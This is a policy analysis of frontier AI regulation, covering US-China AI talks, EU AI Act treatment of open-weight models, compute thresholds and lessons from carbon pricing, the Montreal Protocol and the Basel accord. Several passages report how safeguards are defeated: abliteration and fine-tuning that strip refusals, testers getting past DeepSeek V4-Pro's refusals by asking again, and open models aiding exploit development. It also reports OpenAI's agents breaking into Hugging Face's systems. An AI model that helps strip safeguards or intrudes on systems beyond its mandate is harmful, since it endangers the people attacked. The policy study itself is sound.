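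Chinese officials and scientists have given this view some support. In September, China's foreign ministry rebutted the American companies' calls for a slowdown and warned against "spreading panic". Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount", The Free Press Journal reports. But Gao accepted restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, a risk close to "loss of control" in Western frameworks. Another speaker, Gong Ke, wanted mandatory incident reporting.

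The opposing view is that governments can adopt stricter rules because foreign developers want access to their markets, depend partly on American chips and are behind in AI development. How much stricter the rules can be depends on the reason for relaxing safety requirements.

Lost revenue is a weaker argument for relaxing safety requirements than it may seem. Zhang reports that European companies are moving some work to Chinese models, and that Siemens is putting Alibaba's Qwen into its software. The assistant company Lindy cut its running costs by about 95% when it replaced Claude with a DeepSeek model. If safeguards add 20% to the cost of a service, roughly the reported overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring during development, a developer that dropped all of them could lower a price of 100 to about 83. Lindy would still pay only about 5 for the alternative, so relaxing safety requirements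 would not have kept it as a customer.

Some of the movement had another cause. In June 2026 the Trump administration put export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models, and one of them, Fable 5, briefly went offline worldwide. Zhang cites the Financial Times as saying that this deeply affected European companies, which saw that they could suddenly lose an American supplier.

The worry about losing the lead is more serious, but it depends on whether a law delays releases or slows research. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and a law adds one month of testing before each release. Their lead in released models falls to five months, and it stays there if they can work on the next model during the tests. A law that slowed research by 10% would shrink the lead by 1.2 months every year, and the lead would be gone in five years.

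Foreign competition is a poor argument against the disclosure laws in the three states, which require some paperwork but hardly slow developers down. It is a better argument against Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help improve the next. With two new models a year, the wait could delay developers by four to six months annually if they made no progress in the meantime. They would make considerable progress with older models, so the actual delay would be shorter, but nobody has measured it.

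Limits on chip sales to China can make the lead last longer. Bessent said that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy, and that China was probably "many years behind" in making its own. Chinese companies can get around the limits by renting computers in other countries. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from overseas rental and another 7% from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. By that forecast, closing both routes would remove about two-fifths of China's advanced computing power.

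On 16 November the United States announced that exports of advanced chips to countries including Singapore, Malaysia and Brazil would need licences, with an exemption for companies based in America (Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*). The rule may not last, or may not be strictly enforced. Trump has already suggested that China could buy Nvidia's better Blackwell chips in two or three years.

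Neither chips nor market access helps much with marginal risk. If a foreign developer has already given everyone a model that explains how to make a pathogen, American filters protect people less, however far ahead American companies are. The race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman suggests that a rule covering only some developers can still make a disaster less likely. That result assumes that the team not bound by the rule fears causing a disaster, which is plausible if the disaster is a loss of control over the AI, but less so if it is a weapon used far away.

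### The US-China dialogue

If China and the United States held their developers to similar standards, each government would have less reason to fear that the other's companies would gain from its caution. Their talks have not gone that far. The two governments first discussed AI in September 2026, during trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Guancha's *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能"共同风险"* (2026) reports that, before the talks, US Treasury Secretary Bessent said he wanted to discuss shared risks and expected to cover both open-weight and closed models.

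Days later, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to make the dialogue permanent and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and China calls it the AI Dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits and don't mention any duty on developers.

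On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This could help in an assurance game, but sharing a test doesn't show that anyone has run it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements didn't explain who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert.

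Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. The reported agreement concerns armies, not the companies that develop models, and VOA points out that no written statement from the meeting mentions it. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* had reported that the next round of the AI dialogue would take place on 27 November, but no account of such a meeting had appeared by early December. The Free Press Journal describes the status of both the dialogue and the channel as unclear.

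The talks use the same channels as the trade negotiations, so a dispute over chips could stall them. China's commerce ministry has said that the November chip rules violate the two leaders' understandings, and has threatened countermeasures. It has held back so far, and on 24 November it extended its suspension of curbs on exporting gallium and other minerals to the United States.

At the Hong Kong forum, Gong proposed that the two governments put the warning channel into practice by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents each must report. American lawmakers haven't settled these questions, since SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act treat the theft of a model's weights differently.

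## Open-weight models and what the law cannot recall

Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can then download the model, run it on their own computers and modify it. A government that later decides the model is dangerous can't undo the release, just as a developer can't get stolen weights back. Open-weight models also provide the strongest examples for the marginal-risk argument that a safeguard achieves little once a rival offers the same help without it.

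### Enforcement after release

The EU's strongest power over a dangerous model works best when the developer runs the model itself. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission request that a provider (the company legally responsible for a model) restrict, withdraw or recall it. OpenAI could comply by switching a model off on its servers. DeepSeek could delete the weights it had posted online, but everyone who had already downloaded them would keep a working copy. Many people could download the weights before the Commission requests anything, because the AI Office may hold talks with the provider first, and one terabyte takes a little over two hours to download on a one-gigabit connection.

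The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act depend just as much on timing. An order suspending a release for 45 days would be fully effective if issued before the developer published the weights, but almost useless afterward.

Most safeguards also depend on the developer controlling access. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lists these safeguards. A developer that has published a model's weights can't monitor use, filter every conversation or ban a user. Before release, it can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but someone with the weights can often undo this easily with further training.

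People can also remove refusals without training the model much. One method, "abliteration", finds the internal pattern that accompanies a refusal and deletes it. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, hundreds of abliterated versions of gpt-oss have appeared since OpenAI released that open-weight model in August 2025.

Some open-weight models hardly need modifying. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, helped with exploit development "without pushback" in a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI.

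A regulator may also have nobody to send an order to. The authorities are unlikely to know who runs a model at home. Hosting companies such as Fireworks and Together, which run open models for paying customers, are easier to find, but California's duties for frontier developers don't apply to them because they didn't train the models. The EU likewise treats the developer as the provider, even if another company's website hosts the download. Authorities could still press hosts to remove a model, which would stop casual users but not someone who had saved a copy.

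### The EU's exemption for open-source models

The AI Act exempts open-source developers from some requirements, as long as their models don't pose systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer that qualifies for the exemption need not write technical documentation for the authorities or supply documentation to companies that build on the model. If it is outside the EU, it need not appoint a representative there. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

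To count as open-source under the EU's AI Act, a model's developer must publish its weights, its architecture and information about its use. The developer must also let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) exclude licences that forbid commercial use or require extra permission above a certain number of users. A model can therefore be open-weight without being open-source under the Act.

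The Commission justifies the exemption partly by the transparency that openness provides. That transparency is a reason to waive paperwork but not safety duties, because publishing a model's weights doesn't show that anyone has tested it for dangerous abilities. Developers of open models with systemic risk therefore owe the same evaluations, risk assessments and incident reports as developers of closed ones.

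The EU AI Act doesn't forbid developers to publish a model's weights. The *Code of Practice* (2025) requires signatories to protect a model against theft only until they make its weights available for download. They must still judge the risks acceptable before release, and a sensible safety margin for an open-weight model would assume that somebody will remove its refusals completely.

### When someone else modifies the model

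A person who downloads a model and trains it to stop refusing requests could, in principle, become its provider and take on legal duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. One indicator is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

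Removing safeguards takes far less than that. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. Someone who trained it further on 10,000 harmful examples of 1,000 tokens each would use 10 million tokens, less than a millionth as many. Removing the model's refusals could still change its risk a great deal, so the Commission's indicator can miss the kind of change that its underlying test describes. The guidelines aren't binding, and a court could give more weight to the change in risk.

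The rule is more reasonable if the original developer has safety duties. The Commission argues that a developer can't reasonably foresee how a very large modification will change the risk. This implies that the developer should foresee the effects of small modifications, including the removal of its own safeguards, and take them into account before release. But if the original model falls outside the systemic-risk rules, neither the developer nor the person who modifies the model has to assess that risk.

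### What compute and revenue limits miss

Laws use computing power as a rough measure of danger, and this measure becomes less accurate as developers learn to train models more efficiently. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates that the original GPT-4, which scores 126, took 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train. DeepSeek's V3.2, from December 2025, scores 146 and took an estimated 4.2 × 10^24 operations, a fifth as many. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, a threshold that would cover GPT-4 but not the much more capable V3.2.

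Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, worsens this problem. The Commission counts the computing power used to generate private training data, including any outputs the developer discards, but it doesn't ask the developer to count the computing power used to train the stronger model. If the stronger model uses 100 billion parameters per token, at roughly two operations per parameter, generating a trillion tokens takes 2 × 10^23 operations, or 2% of the EU's threshold. New York's original bill had a separate rule for distilled models, but the amended act doesn't.

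Developers of open-weight models are also more likely than others to stay below the state laws' revenue threshold of $500 million, because once a developer publishes its best model, any hosting company can sell access to it for less than the developer charges.

### Which laws cover DeepSeek V4-Pro?

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the leading open-weight model for cyberattacks in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Epoch's table from May gives no training figures for the earlier GLM-5 models, so it is hard to say which laws would apply to GLM-5.3. DeepSeek V4-Pro, one of the strongest open-weight models when it came out in April, is a better test case because Epoch estimates that its training took 9.7 × 10^24 operations.

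| Law | Main test | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, basic duties | A general-purpose model available in the EU | Covered, but probably exempt from documentation and from appointing a representative |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | More than 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | 3% below the threshold on Epoch's estimate |
| California, and New York and Illinois from 2027 | More than 10^26 operations, and revenue above $500 million for most duties | Not covered, at about a tenth of the computing threshold |
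| FRONTIER Act, if Congress passed it | More than 10^26 operations, plus tests of revenue and spending | Not covered |

It is uncertain whether the EU's systemic-risk duties apply to DeepSeek's model. Epoch labels its estimate of the training compute "Likely", a step below "Confident", and an error of just over 3% would put the model above the threshold. The Commission also counts compute used for fine-tuning and for generating private synthetic data, which DeepSeek presumably knows but outsiders can't easily measure. If the true total is above 10^25, DeepSeek had to notify the Commission within two weeks and can't use the open-source exemption.

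If the total is below 10^25, the Commission could still designate V4-Pro as a model with systemic risk, but there is no sign that it has. It would have to show that the model's capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of the most advanced models, which is difficult when open-weight models trail the frontier by months. A large number of users might make this easier to show.

Another company could also push V4-Pro over the threshold without taking on any duties. Under the one-third rule, it could add up to 3.2 × 10^24 operations without becoming the provider. The modified model would have used about 1.3 × 10^25 operations in total, but as the guidelines are worded, nobody would have to notify the Commission.

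Voluntary American arrangements may have the same gap. A White House framework for reviewing the cyber risks of frontier models reportedly leaves out open ones so far (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report on open-weight models, found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when a developer should publish an advanced model.

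### How far open models trail closed ones

In May 2026 Epoch estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day in that period, it measured the gap back to the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the scores many times from resampled test results. It counted the open model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of these comparisons.

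That is a generous standard. When Epoch required the open model to score higher outright, the gap grew to six months. The real gap may be even longer. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers focus on public ones, and closed developers sometimes hold back their best models.

In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability, the only ability it examined. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. V4-Pro matched a model that was five months older.

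AISI also had the models attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been at the frontier for hacking even when it came out, so V4-Pro was more than seven months behind the frontier on this test. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence than those from its short tasks because it has fewer simulated networks. The networks also lacked the active defenders that a well-protected company would have.

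AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so open models seem to have been catching up. But the frontier moved again in April, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. In October Epoch put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months. None of these figures measures how far behind open models are on biological weapons.

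A model a few months behind the frontier can still do harm. Epoch reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working one-click attacks before the fixes reached users, for roughly $1,000 each. Open models can also be very cheap to run. A full attempt at AISI's network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with the open V4-Pro.

### What a safeguard on a closed model still prevents

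An open-weight rival can reduce the value of a closed model's safeguard. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 1,000 people want to carry out an attack. Fifteen would succeed using the closed model without its safeguard, 10 using the open model, and none without either. Assume that the safeguard works perfectly and that everyone it blocks switches to the open model. The safeguard would then prevent 15 successful attacks if the open model did not exist, but only 5 if it did.

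| | No open model | Open model available |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks if the closed model is unguarded | 15 | 15 |
| Successful attacks if the closed model is guarded | 0 | 10 |
| Attacks the safeguard prevents | 15 | 5 |

The open model has cut the filter's value by two-thirds, so a developer would be right to say that its filter now protects people less. But the filter still prevents five attacks. If each does $100 million of damage, the filter is worth $500 million to society instead of $1.5 billion, and dropping it would be justified only if it cost more than $500 million. A developer that pays for the filter but not for the damage may want to drop it even if it costs much less than that.

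The example also supports applying the same rule to all closed developers, even if the law can't reach the open one. Suppose two equally capable closed models are both unguarded. If only one developer adds a filter, attackers move to the other closed model and 15 still succeed, so each developer can truthfully say that its own filter alone would achieve nothing. If the law makes both add one, it prevents five successes that neither developer could have prevented alone, though it can't prevent the remaining 10.

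Developers of open models can also argue from marginal risk. Publishing the open model adds nothing to the 15 successes while the closed models are unguarded, but it adds 10 once they are guarded. Open and closed developers can therefore each cite the other's weak protection to excuse their own.

OpenAI used a comparison of this kind before it released gpt-oss. According to Transformer, it trained the model for malicious tasks, tested it, and concluded that it wasn't substantially more dangerous than existing models. The test was sensible because it measured what attackers could make of the model. But each release changes the baseline for the next. If five models in a row each raise the success rate by 0.2 percentage points, no single increase looks substantial, but together they raise the rate from zero to 1%. DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss,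 without presenting comparable tests.

The lag makes safeguards on new models more valuable. Suppose the 1,000 attempts are spread evenly over a year and the open model appears after six months. The filter prevents 7.5 attacks in the first half of the year and 2.5 in the second. A developer that dropped its filter at the start because an open model was certain to arrive would allow all 10 attacks, 7.5 of them before the open model appeared. By the time it appears, the developer will probably have a more capable model, for which the filter is again worth more.

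Real success rates are unknown and harder to estimate than test scores. The example also leaves out attackers who can't set up an open model, and warnings a company can give the police about suspicious customers. Both make safeguards on closed models more valuable than the table shows. But if an open model were just as useful to attackers as the closed one, even a perfect filter on the closed model would prevent nothing in the table.

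### The case for open weights

Open weights have benefits that closed models can't fully match. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* credits them with greater transparency, wider testing by outsiders and less market concentration. Some safety research, including work by AISI's own staff, needs direct access to weights. A hospital or a government can run an open model without sending its data to an outside company.

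Users also benefit because nobody can recall the weights. When American export controls briefly took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline in June, its European customers lost access. They would have kept access to an open-weight model they ran themselves.

Open models can also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, The Next Web reports. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos, who runs the safety group SaferAI, thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. For example, a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital needs longer to change its defenses.

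Papadatos seems to be right about hospitals, which may take months to install an update, but Delangue's argument is stronger for a company with skilled engineers. The defence argument is weaker for biological weapons, since a model that helps someone design a vaccine doesn't manufacture or distribute it. Most of the benefits of open weights for research, privacy and competition don't require a model that can help with mass killing. These benefits are good reasons to leave most open-weight models alone, but much weaker reasons to publish the few that would be most dangerous without their safeguards.

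## Designing law for the developers it cannot reach

A law that binds OpenAI and Anthropic may not bind a developer in China or anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model, so legislators have to decide what covered developers may do when an uncovered one is careless. They could allow no exceptions to the safety requirements, let each developer adjust its own safeguards as it sees fit, or have a regulator grant published, temporary exceptions. They could also try to change the uncovered developer's conduct by making access to their market or chips conditional on equivalent protections or by persuading its government to adopt matching rules.

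| Option | Incentive to relax | Who checks the claim about the rival | Likely abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exception | Stays low if the penalty is high enough, but developers have a reason to seek repeal | Nobody, because the rival's conduct changes nothing | Lobbyists exaggerate the rival's carelessness to get the law repealed |
| Developer's own judgement | Returns whenever a rival looks careless | The developer that would benefit | Developers find carelessness when it suits them |
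| Regulator's exception | Developers can't relax alone, but all of them may want an exception | The regulator | Companies lobby for exceptions and renewals |
| Conditional access | Falls if the rival needs the market or the chips | The regulator, using evidence the rival must supply | Governments shut out foreign competitors in the name of safety |
| Matching rules | Largely disappears if both governments enforce them | Each government, for its own companies | A government signs and doesn't enforce |

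### Exceptions within a domestic law

A law without exceptions leaves covered developers worse off, as in the earlier three-developer game, where they each received 85 under the law and 90 without it. They will tell legislators about this loss.

Such a law can also keep a filter in place after it has become useless against attackers because they can use an equally capable open-weight model instead. The filter then still blocks legitimate biologists' requests. This should be rare for frontier models.

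Letting developers judge for themselves avoids that waste. Under OpenAI's competitor clause, for example, the company decides whether its own three conditions hold. A law could turn those conditions into duties, but honest mistakes would still be a problem. Suppose five developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a rival has released a dangerous model without safeguards. The chance that at least one relaxes its safety requirements by mistake is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. The others could then point to that developer as the careless rival.

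A regulator could decide once for everyone. It could test the rival's model, if it is publicly available, and grant an exception that names the safeguard, applies to all covered developers and expires after, say, six months. The exception could also exclude any model more capable than the rival's.

The regulator would count harms that a developer can ignore, such as the five attacks that a closed model's filter still prevented in the earlier open-weight example. It would therefore keep many filters that a developer might drop to save money.

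But an exception would raise each covered developer's payoff from 85 to 90, so every developer would have a reason to ask for one and no commercial reason to object. The regulator would hear mostly from companies. Publishing notice of a planned exception would let others object, although attackers could also learn from a detailed notice which filter was about to be removed. The regulator could publish its reasons and keep the technical details confidential.

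### Writing a reference year into law

Any of these options could include a fixed reference year, like the ones OpenAI and Anthropic use for biological weapons, so that a rival's release could not move a dangerous model below the threshold. Legislators would still need to specify whether the release affects the safeguards required for models above the threshold.

If an AI law measures risk against what is already available, legislators should set that baseline at a year that has already ended. Otherwise, developers could raise the baseline by releasing capable models just before the law takes effect. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which restricted the ozone-destroying chemicals known as CFCs, created a similar incentive, because higher past production could give a country a larger baseline and so a larger allowance. *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol*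 (Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund, 2003) modelled the United States and the rest of the world as two players and found evidence of extra production before the treaty, though not equally on both sides.

A reference year also becomes harder to use as it ages. Testers would struggle to find novices who had never learned anything from a chatbot, and by 2035 even a weak model might count as dangerous compared with the tools of 2021. The Montreal Protocol used 1986 as the base year for the main CFCs and 1991 for the pesticide methyl bromide. An AI law could likewise set a separate year for each danger and let the regulator change it after a public review, but the regulator would then face the same lobbying over reference years as over exceptions.

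### Carbon pricing and the fear of losing industry

The EU has already regulated its own companies without regulating their foreign competitors. Since 2005 its emissions trading system has required power stations and many factories to hold a permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. A steelmaker could avoid the cost by closing a plant in Germany and expanding one in a country without a carbon price, which economists call carbon leakage. Europe would lose jobs, and total emissions would not fall much.

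Most studies of the early years of the EU Emissions Trading System found little or no carbon leakage. Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, used trade data from 2004, 2007 and 2011 and found no evidence that industries with higher carbon costs imported more or exported less after the system began.

Multinational companies should find it easiest to move production, since they already have plants elsewhere. *Searching for Carbon Leaks in Multinational Companies* (2022), by Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, tracked the regional emissions of 1,122 multinationals from 2007 to 2014. The 261 covered by the EU's emissions trading system did not shift emissions out of Europe, even in energy-intensive industries. Colmer, Martin and colleagues compared regulated French manufacturers with similar unregulated ones and found that the regulated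 companies had cut emissions by 14% to 16% without shrinking or outsourcing their dirty production.

Some results point the other way. Borghesi, Franco and Marin (2020) found that regulated Italian companies expanded production at their foreign subsidiaries, especially in industries exposed to trade. In *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (2015), Aichele and Felbermayr estimated that countries with emissions targets under the Kyoto Protocol imported about 8% more carbon from countries without targets, counting the carbon emitted to make the goods. Kyoto covered whole economies, so this finding can be true even if few factories moved because of the EU's permits.

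The permits were also cheap. Their price stayed below €10 a tonne from 2012 until 2018, and many factories received most of theirs free. The studies therefore suggest only that companies don't move abroad to avoid a modest cost. This is a reason to doubt claims that AI developers would lose the market to foreign rivals if they had to publish a framework or run a few more tests. The studies are much weaker evidence about a rule that delays every new model by months.

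The free permits were a kind of regulator's exception. Industries that the European Commission listed as at risk of leakage received more of them. For *Industry Compensation under Relocation Risk*, Martin, Muûls and colleagues (2014) interviewed managers at more than 700 manufacturing firms about how likely they were to move or shrink. They concluded that the EU was substantially overcompensating industry, and that distributing the same number of permits better would have cut the total risk of job losses by more than half. An AI regulator deciding on exceptions could expect similarly exaggerated claims of risk, and would have worse data to check them with.

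The EU is replacing free permits with a charge at the border. Since January 2026, importers of steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity have had to account for the emissions from making them. The charge starts small and reaches its full level in 2034, when the last free permits for these goods end. If making a tonne of imported steel caused two tonnes of emissions and EU permits cost €80 per tonne of emissions, the full charge would be €160. If the steelmaker had already paid a carbon price of €30 per tonne of emissions at home, the importer could deduct €60 and pay €100.

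That deduction gives foreign governments a reason to price carbon themselves, because they can collect money that would otherwise go to the EU. The charge also gives foreign producers a reason to supply verified emissions figures, because the importer must otherwise use default values, which can be higher. An AI law could copy this by presuming that a foreign model is unsafe until its developer shows otherwise.

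A foreign steelmaker can respond by sending its cleanest steel to Europe and selling the rest elsewhere. An AI developer could even more easily apply its filters only in Europe, and Europeans would still be exposed to attacks planned with the unfiltered version.

A border rule for AI models would differ from one for carbon in two deeper ways. Safeguards have no unit like the tonne of carbon, so officials couldn't calculate how much protection a foreign model lacks. Steel also arrives at a port, where an importer has to declare it, but when a European downloads a model's weights, there is no shipment to inspect and often no importer to charge. The rule could cover a foreign company's paid service, because the company has customers and invoices, but it wouldn't cover free copies of the same model.

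### The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions

The Montreal Protocol restricted members' trade with non-members in CFCs, chemicals used to cool refrigerators, propel aerosols and clean electronics. In its original form, it required members to halve their production and consumption of the main CFCs by 1998. Without the trade restrictions, factories could have moved to a country that hadn't joined and exported to members from there.

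Members of the Montreal Protocol had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting CFCs to them in 1993, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997). They also agreed to ban imports from non-members of listed products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A non-member could be exempted by submitting data that convinced members it was complying anyway. Environmental treaties often set conditions like these on trade with non-members, according to *Parties to non Parties Provisions* (2023), a note from SPREP, the Pacific islands' environment programme.

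By 1997, 163 countries had ratified the protocol, and the 24 that had not were home to only about 120 million people. South Korea is the best evidence that the trade restrictions worked. Its production of the chemicals was rising quickly, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. But it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the protocol raised the prospect of a ban on goods made with CFCs. South Korea joined the protocol in 1992.

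Trade restrictions alone had not been enough. Apart from Mexico, very few developing countries joined before 1990, when members agreed to create a fund to pay for the transition. India and China had made clear that they would not join without adequate money. The fund began with $160 million for 1991 to 1993, and members added $80 million to cover those two countries. OECD researchers concluded that nobody could separate the effect of the restrictions from that of the money.

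They argued that the two worked together. Once India and China had joined, outsiders had few markets left, so almost every other country had an interest in joining. In theory, growing membership can also discourage the next country from joining, because it benefits from a healthier ozone layer either way. Wagner (2016), in *Estimating strategic models of international treaty formation*, built a model of ratification dates that allows for both effects.

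Evidence from other treaties fits the more optimistic view. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* compares 647 environmental agreements concluded between 1945 and 2015. Those with more trade restrictions later gained more members and more amendments. The restrictions may not be the cause, since governments may include them mainly in treaties they already take seriously. The paper also notes that Beron and colleagues (2003) disputed whether the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions made it more attractive to join.

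The Montreal Protocol's limits are at least as instructive for AI law. In 1993 its members considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, which would have threatened Korean electronics. They dropped the idea after their technical panel found that traces were very expensive to detect in some goods and undetectable in others. Software written with an unguarded model raises the same problem, because the finished program may carry no sign of which model wrote it.

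Smuggling was a problem even for chemicals that customs officers could inspect. By 1997 smugglers were trading an estimated 20,000 tonnes a year, and treaty members responded by requiring import and export licences. In a briefing to members, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, lists permits for each shipment among further measures (EIA (2025)).

Unlike a smuggled tonne of CFCs, which is used up, one smuggled copy of a model can supply any number of users.

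CFC users could also switch to alternatives. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, found that the Montreal Protocol itself increased research into these alternatives, contrary to the common story that they were already available. An AI law might similarly make safeguards cheaper by creating demand for them. But unlike a refrigerator owner, who is content with a different coolant, someone who wants help with a weapon won't accept a model that refuses.

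Chips resemble CFCs more closely than models do, because they are physical goods and officials can license each shipment. A government could sell advanced chips only to foreign developers that prove they have equivalent protections. In the three-developer game, relaxing is worth 20 to the uncovered developer, so it would comply if the chips were worth more than 20 to it. The exporting government would need access to the developer's safeguards to check them. It couldn't take back chips it had already delivered, but it could refuse the next order. The threat of withholding chips would be weaker if the developer could rent computers abroad, or if the government were willing to trade chips for something else, such as minerals.

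### The Basel accord and whose rules everyone adopts

Bank regulators tried to agree on matching rules in the 1988 Basel accord, which required international banks to hold capital of at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. Capital is mostly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose money. A bank with $100 million in ordinary company loans needed $8 million of capital. Home mortgages had half the weight, so $100 million of those needed only $4 million.

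On one reading, set out in Ethan Kapstein's *Resolving the Regulator's Dilemma* (1989), the Basel accord solved a problem that regulators shared. Each wanted safer banks after the Latin American debt crisis, but none wanted its own banks to lose business to less cautious foreign ones. The case for uniform AI law is almost the same.

In *Redistributive Cooperation* (1998), Oatley and Nabors argued that the accord mainly served the United States. American voters wanted stricter bank rules, and American banks objected that Japanese competitors held less capital. Congress could satisfy both if foreign banks had to bear the cost too. In January 1987 the United States and Britain agreed on a joint standard, which raised the prospect that banks from other countries would have to meet it to operate in New York and London. Japan then joined the negotiations.

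Stock prices fit neither account neatly. In *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks* (1996), John Wagster studied how bank shares reacted to news about the accord. If the accord had removed the Japanese banks' advantage, their shares should have fallen. Instead, their shareholders gained about 32% over the events he studied, while bank shareholders in other countries made no significant gains. One likely reason is that Japanese negotiators had won the right to count 45% of their banks' unrealised gains on shares as capital. That concession lost much of its value when the Tokyo stock market collapsed after 1989.

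Both readings can be partly right. The accord set a common minimum, but powerful countries chose its level while others bargained for terms that suited their banks. Similarly, American AI developers that already run expensive safety tests would benefit from an international rule requiring those tests, and Chinese developers would have reason to ask for different terms. A rule can favour some companies and still make everyone safer, but negotiators will find it harder to agree if one side suspects that safety is a pretext.

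The accord also shows that international agreements can be hard to enforce. The Basel Committee has no legal power over its members, so each country writes and enforces its own version. Members later began to review one another's versions, and in 2014 they graded the EU's rules "materially non-compliant", but the grade carried no penalty.

The EU has since used something like a published, time-limited exception. Its banking law let the Commission postpone new Basel rules on trading risk by up to two years if other countries implemented them differently. Because the United States was late, the Commission postponed the rules from January 2025 to January 2026, and then to January 2027, each time to protect European banks from less strictly regulated rivals. It announced each delay openly and gave it an end date, but the first delay led to a second. The two-year legal limit mattered more than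 the promise that each delay was temporary.

The Commission could check whether American banking rules had changed by reading them. An AI regulator would also need to know what safeguards a foreign developer actually uses, and much of that is visible only inside the company. Matching AI rules would therefore need inspections or outside evaluators that both governments trust. Anthropic recommends that harmonised law extend to "standards of evidence", because two countries could adopt identical wording and accept very different proof.

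Frontier AI has one advantage over banking in that most of the leading developers are in two countries, so an agreement between the United States and China would cover more of the field than one between any other pair. But neither country has the leverage that New York and London had, because an international bank needed a licence and customers in those cities, while a developer that gives its model away has no American sales to lose. Its own government could still stop it from publishing the next model, so matching rules are the only one of the five options that directly governs a foreign developer's decision to release weights.
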